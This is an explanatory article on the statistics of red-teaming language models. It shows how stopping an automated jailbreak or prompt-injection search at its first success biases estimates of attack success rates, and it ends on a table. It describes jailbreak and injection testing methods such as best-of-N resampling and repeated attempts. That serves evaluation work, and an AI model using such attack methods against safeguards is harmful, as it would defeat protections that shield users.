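# Estimating attack success rates when an adaptive search stops at its first success

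## Attempts, runs and the meanings of a success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the standard measure of how well an AI system's safeguards withstand deliberate attack. Testers collect a set of requests the system should refuse or harms it should prevent, attack the system on each one, and report how often they succeed. Testing a system by attacking it is called red teaming. In automated red teaming, a program, often another language model, writes and sends the attacks, so a single test can involve thousands or even millions of queries.

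A request is one test item. An attempt is one query to the system under test (the target), with one response and one verdict. The verdict comes from a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model. A run is a sequence of attempts on one request. In many automated tests, a run ends at the first success or, if none comes, at a preset limit called the cap, N. A run's stopping time, T, is the number of its first successful attempt. Tossing a coin 100 times and counting the heads produces a different kind of data from tossing it until the first head. Logs of automated attacks are often of the second kind, and formulas for a fixed number of tosses do not necessarily apply to them.

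### Why testers repeat attempts, and why they stop

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. Testing each request only once therefore understates what a persistent attacker can get. CAISI's *Technical Blog* (January 2025) describes a test in which staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tried to divert an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet into five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The staff argue that an attacker who can easily retry will probably succeed eventually, so a test with several attempts may be more realistic.

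It is harder to say how many attempts are realistic. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's safety and capability report on the model, describes some tests that gave an attacker 200 attempts per scenario. It calls this set-up deliberately permissive, because real attackers do not know the deployment they face and each retry raises their risk of detection.

Stopping at the first success saves money. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 159 harmful requests with a cap of 10,000 attempts on each, or up to 1.59 million attempts per model. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successes came within the first 100 attempts, so most of the attempts would have been wasted if the runs had continued after a success.

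Searches also stop at their first success because one harmful answer is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail on a given request, and a second adds little to the proof. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "existence proof" for red teaming that looks for examples of failure without trying to count them. The stopping rule does no harm for that purpose, but it matters when someone wants to estimate a rate from the same log. A run that ended at its first success leaves a stopped record, which doesn't show how the next attempt would have gone. A fixed-length record comes from a test whose number of attempts was set in advance, regardless of their outcomes, as with CAISI's 25 and Anthropic's 200.

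### Three quantities under one name

Testers use "attack success rate" for at least three quantities, which can differ by a factor of fifty or more on the same system.

The per-attempt rate, p, is the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds, where that chance is constant. ASR@k, the attack success rate at k attempts, is the expected share of requests on which a run succeeds within k attempts. Anthropic's system card reports both types of figure for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads while it works. In coding tasks, with the model's extended thinking on and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of all attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%) had at least one success among their 200 attempts. Anthropic calls the first figure "attempt-level" ASR, which is an average of per-attempt rates over all the scenarios,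 and the second "scenario-level" ASR, which is an estimate of ASR@200.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For another model in the same test, Claude Mythos 5, an extra layer of protection lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Differences that small may well be noise, but a reader who saw only one measure would form a different impression of the safeguard depending on which one it was.

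Few publications label their rates so clearly. In an earlier post on browser agents, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment but still reported an attempt-level ASR, the percentage of attacks each model encountered that succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues object to the term "attack success rate" because it suggests a fraction of attacks, when most published figures are fractions of goals. A tester can raise such a figure just by making success on each goal easier. Their main example is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one on the same Llama 2 model. Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses to each request with the newer method and judged the most promising, but judged a single response with the older method. The two percentages estimate different things, so the gap between them is not evidence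 that either method is stronger.

The third quantity is how often one particular attack works when someone resends it unchanged. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly by generating 384 attacks and sending each one, word for word, 50 times to the same target. Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, and a second group had rates well above it. The average over all the attacks is the ordinary single-try rate, which can be the same whether a few attacks work dependably or many work once in a while. An attack that a search selected because it succeeded can have a repeat rate far above the per-attempt rate but still far below 100%. Hughes and colleagues found that their successful prompts worked again only about 20% of the time.

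A hypothetical request illustrates how the three rates can differ. Suppose that every attempt uses a fresh prompt, that one prompt in 100 has a 20% chance of success, and that the rest have none. The per-attempt rate is then 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts is about 86%. Any prompt that has succeeded must be one of those with a 20% chance, so its repeat rate is 20%. All three figures are correct, but if a report called any one of them "the attack success rate", readers would not know which rate it meant.

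### Independent attempts at a constant rate

The link between the per-attempt rate and success within k attempts is simple if two conditions hold: the chance p stays the same from one attempt to the next, and no attempt's outcome affects another's. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of the first k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P(T ≤ k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

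Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example with p = 0.01. The chance of success is 1% in one attempt and about 60% within 90 attempts, although the attack is no better. Half of all runs would succeed by attempt 69.

In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues supplement the arithmetic with an experiment in which they gave a Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests in their original wording. One of their judges, a language model that checked each answer for refusal and scored how specific and convincing it was, counted no successes in the baseline test. When they drew 100 responses to each request, the same judge counted a success on half of the requests. With a cruder judge, which only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

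Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive search, in which later attempts depend on the results of earlier ones, or a set of requests that differ in difficulty. If 100 requests all have p = 0.01, the expected ASR@1 is 1% and the expected ASR@90 is about 60%. If instead attacks always succeed on one request and never on the other 99, ASR@1 and ASR@90 are both 1%. Most real sets lie somewhere between these cases. When attempts are independent, unequal rates can only lower ASR@k relative to the formula's value at the average rate, because each further increase in p adds less to the chance of success within k attempts than the one before (the curve is concave in p).

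Published results fall short of what a uniform success rate would predict. If every coding scenario in Anthropic's test had the average rate of 0.56%, the formula would predict a success within 200 attempts on about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but only 13 had one. In the companion test on computer use, the rate over all attempts was almost the same, 0.54%, which would predict a success in about 9 of 14 scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes fell in a single scenario. Dependence between attempts could account for part of the shortfall in the coding test, but differences between scenarios are the likelier cause. The CAISI result shows a similar shortfall. At a uniform rate of 57%, 25 attempts would almost always include a success, but the average reached only 80%.

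Converting an average per-attempt rate into an ASR@k therefore requires knowing how the rate varies across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this in their own experiment when they varied how randomly the model chose its words. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests went from a practically zero chance of success to a small one.

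### Bias, confidence intervals and the bootstrap

An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown quantity, such as dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts. Its bias is the difference between the average guess it would give over many repeats of the whole experiment and the true value. Even an unbiased estimator can give a wrong guess in a single experiment by chance. Some estimators that are unbiased for fixed-length records become biased when runs stop at their first success.

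A confidence interval reflects the part of the error that is due to chance. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. More data make the interval narrower but do not necessarily remove bias, so a large experiment with a biased estimator can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

Repeating the experiment is usually too expensive, and the textbook formulas cover only certain estimators. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed a general substitute that uses the existing data. The analyst treats the n observations as the whole population, each with weight 1/n, and draws n observations from them at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes the estimate from this sample, repeats the process many times, and uses the spread of the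 recomputed estimates to approximate the spread that real repetitions would have shown.

In Efron's simplest example, every outcome is 0 or 1, like a judge's verdicts. Suppose a fixed-length record of ten independent attempts contains three successes, an estimated rate of 30%. Each artificial sample consists of ten draws from that record with replacement, so every draw has a 30% chance of being a success. The recomputed rates have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, and 92% of them lie between 10% and 50%. Replacement is essential because ten draws without it would return the same ten verdicts in a different order, with a rate of exactly 30% every time.

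The bootstrap is approximate, and its errors are noticeable in small samples. In one simulation, Efron used it to estimate the typical error of the median of a sample of 13 values. Over 200 trials, the estimates averaged 1.01, close to the true value of 0.95, but their standard deviation was 0.31.

Efron's method also assumes a random sample of n independent observations from one distribution. In a log of attacks, either runs or attempts could be treated as the observations. Run-level resampling redraws whole runs or whole requests and keeps the order inside each run. Attempt-level resampling redraws or shuffles the attempts inside a run. Whether an interval is meaningful depends largely on which of the two the tester chose and on how the runs ended.

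### Five runs

A small invented data set illustrates these questions. A tester attacks five requests, with one run on each and a cap of 1,000 attempts per run. Four runs succeed, and the fifth reaches the cap without succeeding.

| Request | Stopping time (T) | Attempts in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 50 |
| D | 400 | 400 |
| E | none by 1,000 | 1,000 |

The log contains 1,462 attempts, whereas a fixed-length test of 1,000 attempts per request would have needed 5,000. The run for request E is censored because it ended before any success, so the tester knows only that its stopping time exceeds 1,000.

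The observed success curve is the share of runs that had succeeded by attempt k, plotted against k. It starts at zero and rises only at attempts 2, 10, 50 and 400, by 20 percentage points each time. The table compares it with the formula for a constant success rate of 0.01 per request.

| Attempts (k) | Observed success curve | 1 − (1 − p)^k at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
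| 100 | 60% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 80% | over 99.9% |

The observed curve rises earlier than the formula predicts and then falls below the prediction, as expected from a mixture of easy and hard requests. No other constant rate fits much better. If the rate were high enough to make successes at attempts 2 and 10 unsurprising, the run on request E would almost certainly have succeeded long before the cap.

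We can read the curve by counting the runs that had succeeded by each k, without modeling the attack or assuming a constant rate. The curve is still an estimate from five requests, with one run each. Another run on request A might have taken 40 attempts instead of 2, and we can't tell from the log how likely that was, because it has no record of request A after the second attempt.

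## What stopping at the first success does to an estimate

When a search stops at its first success, the attempts missing from its record don't affect some estimates but make others wrong by a factor of five or even a hundred, depending on the quantity the tester wants to estimate and the formula used.

### The observed success curve is unbiased

For any k up to the cap, the record of a run that stopped at its first success shows whether at least one of the first k attempts succeeded, just as the full record would if the run had continued to the cap. If the first success came at or before attempt k, later attempts couldn't change that result. If there was no success by attempt k, the run was still going, so the log contains all k verdicts and shows that none of those attempts succeeded.

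If each run scores 1 when it succeeds by attempt k and 0 otherwise, its expected score is P(T ≤ k), the run's chance of success within k attempts. The observed success curve at k is the average of these scores, so its expected value is the average of those chances, which is ASR@k. The curve is therefore an unbiased estimate of ASR@k at every k up to the cap, both for the tested requests and for any larger collection from which the tester drew them at random.

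The proof does not assume that attempts are independent or equally likely to succeed, so it covers adaptive search. Suppose a search's first attempt succeeds 10% of the time and its second, informed by the first failure, succeeds 30% of the time. The chance of success within two attempts is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. Out of 100 runs, we expect 10 to stop at the first attempt and 27 at the second, so the expected curve passes through the correct values, 10% and 37%. The cap can still matter if the search strategy depends on it. A search designed for 1,000 attempts may use the first ten to explore, and its curve at k = 10 does not show what a search designed for ten attempts would achieve.

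Nguyen and colleagues write out the usual definition of ASR, which counts a request as a success if any of its responses passes. They allow a request to have fewer than the maximum number of responses, since the search may stop early. ASR defined this way is the value of the observed success curve at the maximum, k, so two such figures are comparable only at the same k. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing 392 tries with one try to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under treatment with three-year survival in the control group.

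Stopping does reduce precision, except at k = N, where the result would still have been 80% if the tester had continued all five runs to the cap. The loss is greatest at k = 1. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that with n independent attempts on one request, the variance of the estimated single-attempt rate is p(1 − p)/n. At k = 1 the observed success curve uses only the first attempt, so its variance is p(1 − p), 1,000 times that of a fixed-length record of 1,000 attempts. Testers get the extra precision by averaging over every possible choice of k attempts from the fixed-length record. This averaging is not valid for a stopped record because its only success always comes last.

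### The average of 1/T

A tester may also want the per-attempt rate, p. In a fixed-length record the natural estimate is the share of attempts that succeeded. In a stopped record that share is one success in T attempts, or 1/T, and averaging it over the runs looks reasonable. If attempts are independent with a constant p and the cap is high enough to ignore, the expected value is

E[1/T] = Σ (1/t) × p(1 − p)^(t−1) = −p ln p / (1 − p)

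where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the last step uses the series for the logarithm. At p = 0.01 the result is about 0.047, nearly five times the true rate.

The average of 1/T is too high for every p between 0 and 1. A run succeeds at its first attempt with probability p and then scores 1, so first-attempt successes alone contribute exactly p, the correct value. Later successes push the average above p. At p = 0.01, successes at the second attempt add 0.00495 and those at the third add about 0.0033. No run can score below zero to offset these additions.

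| True rate (p) | Expected average of 1/T | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.4 times |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 2.6 times |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 4.7 times |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 6.9 times |

More runs do not remove the bias, which also distorts comparisons. A safeguard that cuts the per-attempt rate tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, would appear to cut it by a factor of only 6.7.

Statisticians know the same effect from multi-armed bandits, a standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) uses stopping at the first success as an example of "optimistic" stopping, which biases the sample mean upward even when data collection is not otherwise adaptive. A follow-up, *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020), examines tests that stop when they cross a threshold or reach a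 preset maximum length. The overall bias is still upward, but it combines an upward bias in the runs that crossed the threshold with a downward bias in those that reached the maximum length.

Capped attack runs behave the same way. With p = 0.001 and a cap of 1,000, about 63% of runs succeed, and among them 1/T averages about 1.1%, over ten times the true rate. The other 37% score zero, which brings the average over all runs to 0.67%. A tester who drops the failed runs because they have no stopping time removes the zeros that lower the estimate. In the five-run data, the average of 1/T is 12.5% if request E counts as zero and 15.6% without it.

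### Successes divided by attempts

The other common estimate is the total number of successes in the log divided by the total number of attempts. For the five runs, this is 4/1,462, or 0.27%, about 1/45 of the average of 1/T.

If every request has the same p and attempts are independent, this pooled rate is by far the better of the two. Each attempt made succeeds with probability p, so the expected number of successes in a run is p times the expected number of attempts. With a cap of N attempts, the expected number of successes is 1 − (1 − p)^N and the expected number of attempts is [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p, so their ratio is p for any N.

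A small bias remains when there are few runs, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. *The Retry Tax* (2026), a paper on retrying failed tasks, describes a similar case in which the share of tasks completed and the number of attempts made before stopping each have unbiased estimates, but the ratio of those estimates is slightly biased. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows.

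Unequal difficulty does much more damage, and more runs do not repair it. Hard requests use up many attempts and easy ones very few, so the pooled rate is a weighted average in which each request's weight is the number of attempts it absorbed. Suppose half the requests have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001, with a cap of 1,000. An easy request takes two attempts on average and a hard one about 632. The easy requests supply half the test set but only 0.3% of the attempts. With many runs the pooled rate tends to

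(1 + 0.632) / (2 + 632.3) ≈ 0.0026

while the true mean of the per-attempt rates is about 0.25. The pooled rate is nearly 100 times too low. The average of 1/T, at about 0.35, is too high but much closer.

The pooled rate also depends on the cap the tester sets, which has nothing to do with the target. The table shows what each estimate tends to in this example as the cap rises. The true mean rate is 25% in every row.

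| Cap (N) | Successes / attempts | Average of 1/T | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 35% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 35% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.26% | 35% | 82% |

A developer who gave attackers ten times as many attempts could thus report a lower "attack success rate" for the same model, even though the attacks succeeded on more requests. The last column correctly rises with the cap because it estimates ASR@N, which also rises with the cap.

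Published evaluations use both formulas. In *CORTEX*, Dinu and Zeba (2026) describe a benchmark for AI coding agents whose headline attack rate pools all attempts. A separate figure gives the average of the per-case success rates. They note that the two differ when cases have different numbers of attempts. With the same fixed number of attempts per case, the two formulas agree and both are unbiased. In stopped records, the attempt counts differ because the outcomes determine them, and the case-weighted figure becomes the average of 1/T. Dinu and Zeba avoid part of the problem by treating an adaptive attack on a case as a single trial with its own fixed budget, so they count successful runs, as in the observed success curve.

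The pooled rate is a valid measure of the attacker's effort. In the five-run log, the tester made 1,462 attempts for four successes, or about 366 attempts per success. That figure describes this attacker's effort under this cap and with this mix of requests. The pooled rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the next attempt on a typical request will succeed.

### Sampling until a set number of successes

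Stopping at a success is an old and deliberate design in statistics. Haldane (1945), in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, came to it through the problem of counting blood cells. In a count of 1,000 cells, a type that makes up 20% gets an estimate of 20 ± 1.3%, more precise than many purposes need. A type that makes up 1% gets 1 ± 0.31%, too rough to distinguish reliably from 2%. Choosing the right sample size in advance requires knowing the frequency that the count is meant to estimate.

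The solution is to fix the number of successes, r, and let the number of attempts, n, vary. Statisticians call this inverse sampling. The obvious estimate, r/n, is too high for the same reason as 1/T, although the bias is much smaller when r is large. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that subtracting one from both numbers removes the bias:

estimate of p = (r − 1)/(n − 1)

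The stopping rule makes the last attempt a success every time, and the formula leaves it out. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* gives the general form of a fuller argument, which starts from the first attempt. Counting that attempt as 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of p. Once we know r and n, the other r − 1 successes are equally likely to be anywhere among the first n − 1 attempts, so the chance that the first attempt succeeded is (r − 1)/(n − 1). This is the average of the noisy estimate given r and n. Using it instead keeps the estimate unbiased and removes the noise that came from the order of the results.

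For example, if the fifth success on a request comes at attempt 401, the unbiased estimate is 4/400, or 1%, whereas r/n gives about 1.25%. For small p, r/n is too high by about 25% on average with five successes and by about 1% with 100. According to Lengyel, the standard error of Haldane's estimate is roughly p√((1 − p)/(r − 2)), which shrinks in proportion to p when p is small. About 100 successes therefore give a relative error near 10% whether the attack works once in a hundred attempts or once in a million. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) uses the method to build unbiased estimators whose average sample size is close to the theoretical minimum.

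Red teams could apply this directly. If attempts succeed independently at a constant rate, r separate runs on the same request, each continued to its first success, together form one inverse sample with r successes. But most logs contain only one run per request, so r = 1 and Haldane's formula becomes 0/(n − 1). This is zero for every run that took more than one attempt, and undefined (0/0) when the first attempt succeeds.

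Substituting a good estimate of p into 1 − (1 − p)^k can also give a biased estimate of ASR@k, and the direction of the bias depends on how sampling ended. *The Retry Tax* shows that the result is too low on average in fixed-length records, because the formula is concave in p. For inverse sampling with k = 2, Lengyel finds that substituting r/n gives values that are too high by about 2p/(r − 1).

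### What a single capped run can reveal about p

It would be natural to look for a cleverer formula for r = 1, but none exists if the estimate has to be unbiased. Let f(t) be the estimate the tester reports when the run succeeds at attempt t, and let g be the estimate when it reaches the cap. Write q for 1 − p. For the estimate to be unbiased, the following must hold for every value of p:

f(1)(1 − q) + f(2)(1 − q)q + … + f(N)(1 − q)q^(N−1) + g q^N = 1 − q

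Both sides are polynomials in q, so they are equal for every q only if the coefficients of each power match. The constant term gives f(1) = 1. The coefficient of q gives f(2) − f(1) = −1, so f(2) = 0. The higher powers require f(3) = f(2), f(4) = f(3) and so on up to g = f(N), so these are all zero too. The only unbiased estimate of p from one capped run is therefore 1 if the first attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Lengyel reaches the same conclusion for a run without a cap.

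This is a special case of a general theory that Girshick, Mosteller and Savage published in 1946. *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation* (Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha, 2020) reviews it. In this theory, a record is a path on a grid that moves one step right for a failure and one step up for a success, and the stopping rule determines where paths end. The unbiased estimate of p is the share of paths to the observed endpoint that begin with a success. With a fixed number of attempts, that share is the ordinary success rate. Suppose instead that a test stops at three successes or five failures, whichever comes first, and ends with five failures and one success. Five paths lead to that endpoint and one of them begins with the success, so the estimate is 1/5, while the ordinary success rate is 1/6. When a run stops at its first success, only one path leads to each endpoint,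 so the estimate is 1 if T = 1 and 0 otherwise. *Completeness in the Sequential Case* (Lehmann and Stein, 1950) extended this work by establishing when such an estimate is the only unbiased one.

The drawback is a large variance. At p = 0.01, the estimate from one run has a standard deviation of about 0.1, ten times p. Reducing the standard error to 10% of p requires 9,900 runs. With a cap of 1,000 attempts per run, those runs would use about 990,000 attempts, but only the first attempt in each would affect the estimate. If the requests are equally hard, pooling gives the same precision with about 10,000 attempts.

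When requests differ in their success rates, the wasteful estimate can be better. Its average over requests is the share of first attempts that succeeded, which is the observed success curve at k = 1. In the example with rates of 0.5 and 0.001, a test of 100 requests, 50 of each kind, would give an average of about 25% with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The pooled rate would be close to 0.26% and would vary little from test to test. On the five-run data, the share of successful first attempts is zero out of five, an unbiased but nearly useless estimate.

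With one run per request, capped at N attempts, no formula can estimate ASR@k without bias when k exceeds N, even if all attempts are independent. Any formula's expected value is a polynomial in q of degree N or less, but ASR@k is 1 − q^k, which has degree k. Predictions beyond the cap need extra assumptions, such as a fitted distribution of difficulty.

A cap also rules out an unbiased estimate of 1/p, the expected number of attempts an attacker needs. Under a cap, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in p, which stays finite as p approaches zero, while 1/p grows without limit. In *Some Further Aspects of Sequential Estimation of 1/p*, Sinha and Bhattacharyya review the result that an unbiased estimate requires a plan with no upper limit on its length. Under inverse sampling without a cap, attempts divided by successes is unbiased for 1/p. For a single run this ratio is T,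 even though 1/T is a badly biased estimate of p. In the five-run log, the four successful runs took 115.5 attempts on average, but quoting that as the typical effort would ignore the request that 1,000 attempts failed to break.

### The same likelihood with a different bias

Request C's run stopped at its first success, on attempt 50. A fixed-length test of 50 attempts could also produce exactly one success. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of p. It is p(1 − p)^49 for the stopped run and 50p(1 − p)^49 for the fixed-length test, where the success could have come on any of the 50 attempts. The factor of 50 does not depend on p, so the two curves have the same shape and both peak at p = 1/50.

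This holds for any stopping rule that uses only the results so far. Such a rule determines whether another attempt takes place but does not affect whether it succeeds, so it contributes no factor that depends on p. Kazdan and colleagues use this fact to justify a test that repeatedly directs attempts to the requests with the fewest successes. They assume that every attempt on a request is an independent draw with the same chance of success, and they explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreak prompting, in which earlier results change that chance.

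Yet the estimate 1/50 is unbiased in the fixed-length test and biased upward in the stopped one. Bias depends on the average estimate across all the records the test could have produced, and the stopping rule determines which records are possible. The fixed-length test could have ended with no successes or with seven, while the stopped run could have ended at attempt 1 with an estimate of 100%.

Frequentists judge a method by how it performs over many repetitions, so they therefore treat the stopping rule as part of the data. It affects confidence intervals as well as bias. For one success in 50 attempts, the standard exact 95% interval is 0.05% to 10.6% if the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance, and 0.05% to 7.3% if the tester stopped at the first success. The lower ends agree because "at least one success in 50 attempts" and "a first success by attempt 50" are the same event.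 The upper ends differ because the fixed-length calculation uses the probability of at most one success in 50 attempts, while the other uses the probability that a run lasts at least 50 attempts.

Under the likelihood principle, two records with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about p. On this view, it is odd for an interval to depend on what the tester would have done after a different result. Bayesian inference follows the principle automatically, because it multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which represents one's earlier beliefs about p, and then rescales the result, which cancels the factor of 50. With a prior that treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the 95% interval is about 0.5% to 10.4% under either stopping rule.

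The Bayesian estimate depends on the prior, and the choice of prior matters a great deal when each request has at most one success. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of p after a success at attempt T is 2/(T + 2). If every request had p = 0.01, these estimates would average about 6.4%, even further from the true rate than the average of 1/T. With a prior that matches the real mix of requests, the bias disappears. In the example with rates of 0.5 and 0.001, a success at the first attempt almost certainly came from an easy request, and the Bayesian estimate is 49.9%. A success at attempt 10 is about equally likely to have come from either kind, and the estimate is about 25%. By attempt 20, the estimate is 0.15%. Averaged over all runs, the estimates equal the true mean of 25%, even though each run stopped at its first success.

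A frequentist could still object, correctly, that the estimates are biased for each kind of request taken separately. The frequentist calculation averages over possible records with p fixed, while the Bayesian one averages over possible values of p given the record. A tester who wants the average over a set of requests needs the assumed mix of difficulties to be close to the real one, and five stopping times are far too few to show whether it is.

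## Resampling attempts inside a run

A tester who has made 1,000 attempts on a request can simulate a run of ten by picking any ten of them. The tester can simulate many such runs from one record without further queries, and averaging over them gives a smoother and more precise curve than a single run per request. The method is sound if the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance. If the tester stopped at the first success, resampling the attempts nearly always moves that success earlier, so the attack looks faster than it was.

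### Records of fixed length

Suppose a record holds n attempts on one request, c of them successful, and the tester wants the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Of these choices, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The share with at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021 for AI models that write computer code, where the same quantity is called pass@k. For a record of ten attempts with three successes, the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 53%, for two attempts and 1 − 21/252, or 92%, for five. For eight or more it is 100%, because only seven attempts failed and any eight must include a success.

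*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased. Each fixed set of k attempts scores 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise, so the expected score of any set is the request's chance of success within k attempts. The estimator averages these scores over all possible sets of k from the n recorded attempts, and an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased even when the sets overlap. The proof requires that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, whether early or late in the record, and that the outcomes could not influence n.

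Resampling makes the estimate much more precise. Walder and Karkhanis show that, for a long record, the variance is close to k²p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n. With p = 0.01, k = 10 and n = 1,000, the true chance of success is 9.6% and the estimate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 29 points for a single run of ten attempts.

No estimator can be unbiased for every p when k exceeds n, for the same reason as with capped runs. Walder and Karkhanis trace the result to a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950. Software may not warn the user when k is too large. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) includes a short program for the estimator that returns 100% whenever the record has fewer than k failures. When k exceeds n, the record always has fewer than k failures, so the program would return 100% even if every attempt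 on a request had failed.

A simpler formula puts the observed success rate into the equation for independent attempts, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. As the previous section noted, this estimate is biased low. In resampling terms, this is because it gives the chance of a success in k draws *with* replacement, which can pick the same failure several times and so include fewer than k different attempts. The bias can be large when k is close to n. With k = n = 10 and p = 0.1, the true chance of at least one success is 65%, but the simpler formula averages 49%.

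Drawing with replacement has the same effect when a judge grades answers on a scale and the attacker wants the most harmful of k answers. Walder and Karkhanis extend the unbiased estimator to graded scores by averaging the highest score over all sets of k attempts. Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 9. The highest scores in the three possible pairs are 2, 9 and 9, which average 6.7. A bootstrap that draws pairs with replacement will sometimes pick the same answer twice, which lowers the average to 5.8.

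The distortion can carry over into confidence intervals. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests for every combination of attack, defense and target model, then calculated intervals by redrawing both the requests and the attempts. One attack succeeded at least once on 67% of requests against one model (95% interval 51% to 70%) and on 15% against another (5% to 17%). Both intervals lie mostly below the estimate, as expected when attempts are redrawn with replacement. A request with one success in 100 attempts loses it in 37% of redraws (0.99^100), while a request with no successes can never gain one. Zhang and colleagues call the lower ends conservative. They used them to show that the attack did better than two simpler ones, so the distortion made their test stricter. An upper end that is too low would be a problem for a developer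 who wants to show that a safeguard holds.

### The Best-of-N bootstrap

Hughes and colleagues wanted to know the expected success rate at every budget up to 10,000 attempts, or 7,200 for images and audio. Repeating whole runs of that length would have been too expensive, so they simulated the repetitions from a single record for each of their 159 requests.

For each request, they drew attempts at random from its record, without replacement, until they drew a success or reached a given budget. The share of requests with a success was the success rate of one simulated trajectory. They generated 100 trajectories and plotted the mean at each budget, with the standard deviation as the error bar. They say readers should interpret the result as the expected rate over many trajectories, not the observed rate of one.

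With fixed-length records, the mean would approximate the estimator of Chen and colleagues. But Hughes and colleagues had stopped each run at its first success. A run that succeeded at attempt T left T − 1 failures followed by one success. Random drawing puts that success in any of the T positions with equal probability, so the chance of drawing it within the first k attempts is

min(1, k/T)

With n = T and c = 1, the exact formula gives the same answer, 1 − (T − k)/T = k/T, for any k up to T. Replacing the simulation with the formula therefore removes the random noise but not the bias.

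For the same run, the observed success curve is 0 before attempt T and 1 from then on. The resampled curve is above 0 from the first attempt and also reaches 1 at T. If a run reaches the cap without success, both curves stay at 0. Averaged over requests, the resampled curve is therefore at or above the observed curve at every k, and the two are equal at the cap. Since the observed curve is unbiased, any bias in the resampled estimate of ASR@k is upward. In a single experiment, the resampled estimate could still fall below the true value by chance.

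At k = 1, the method reduces to the average of 1/T, which the previous section showed is biased upward. The table extends the comparison to larger budgets for a request with p = 0.01 and a cap high enough to ignore. The last column shows how many real attempts are needed to reach the resampled figure.

| Attempts (k) | True chance of success | Average resampled estimate | Attempts really needed |
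|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | about 5 |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | about 32 |
| 50 | 39% | 67% | about 111 |
| 100 | 63% | 85% | about 190 |

The relative error is largest at small budgets, but the gap in percentage points is widest in the middle of the curve. Neither more requests nor more simulated trajectories would shrink the gap.

Drawing with replacement would not fix the method. The chance of a success in k draws would be 1 − (1 − 1/T)^k, which is still 1/T at k = 1. With p = 0.01 and k = 100, the average estimate would be about 72%, closer to the true 63% but still too high. At the cap, the estimate would be too low, because a simulated run could miss the one success that the real run found.

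### An error bar that shrinks to zero

In the five-run data set from the first section, four runs succeeded at attempts 2, 10, 50 and 400, and the fifth reached the cap of 1,000. The table shows how resampling affects the error bar for these runs. It gives the exact values that the mean and standard deviation of simulated trajectories would approach as their number grows.

| Attempts (k) | Observed success curve | Resampled curve | Error bar (percentage points) |
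|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.5% | ±12 |
| 5 | 20% | 32% | ±12 |
| 10 | 40% | 44.5% | ±9 |
| 100 | 60% | 65% | ±9 |
| 399 | 60% | 80% | ±1 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

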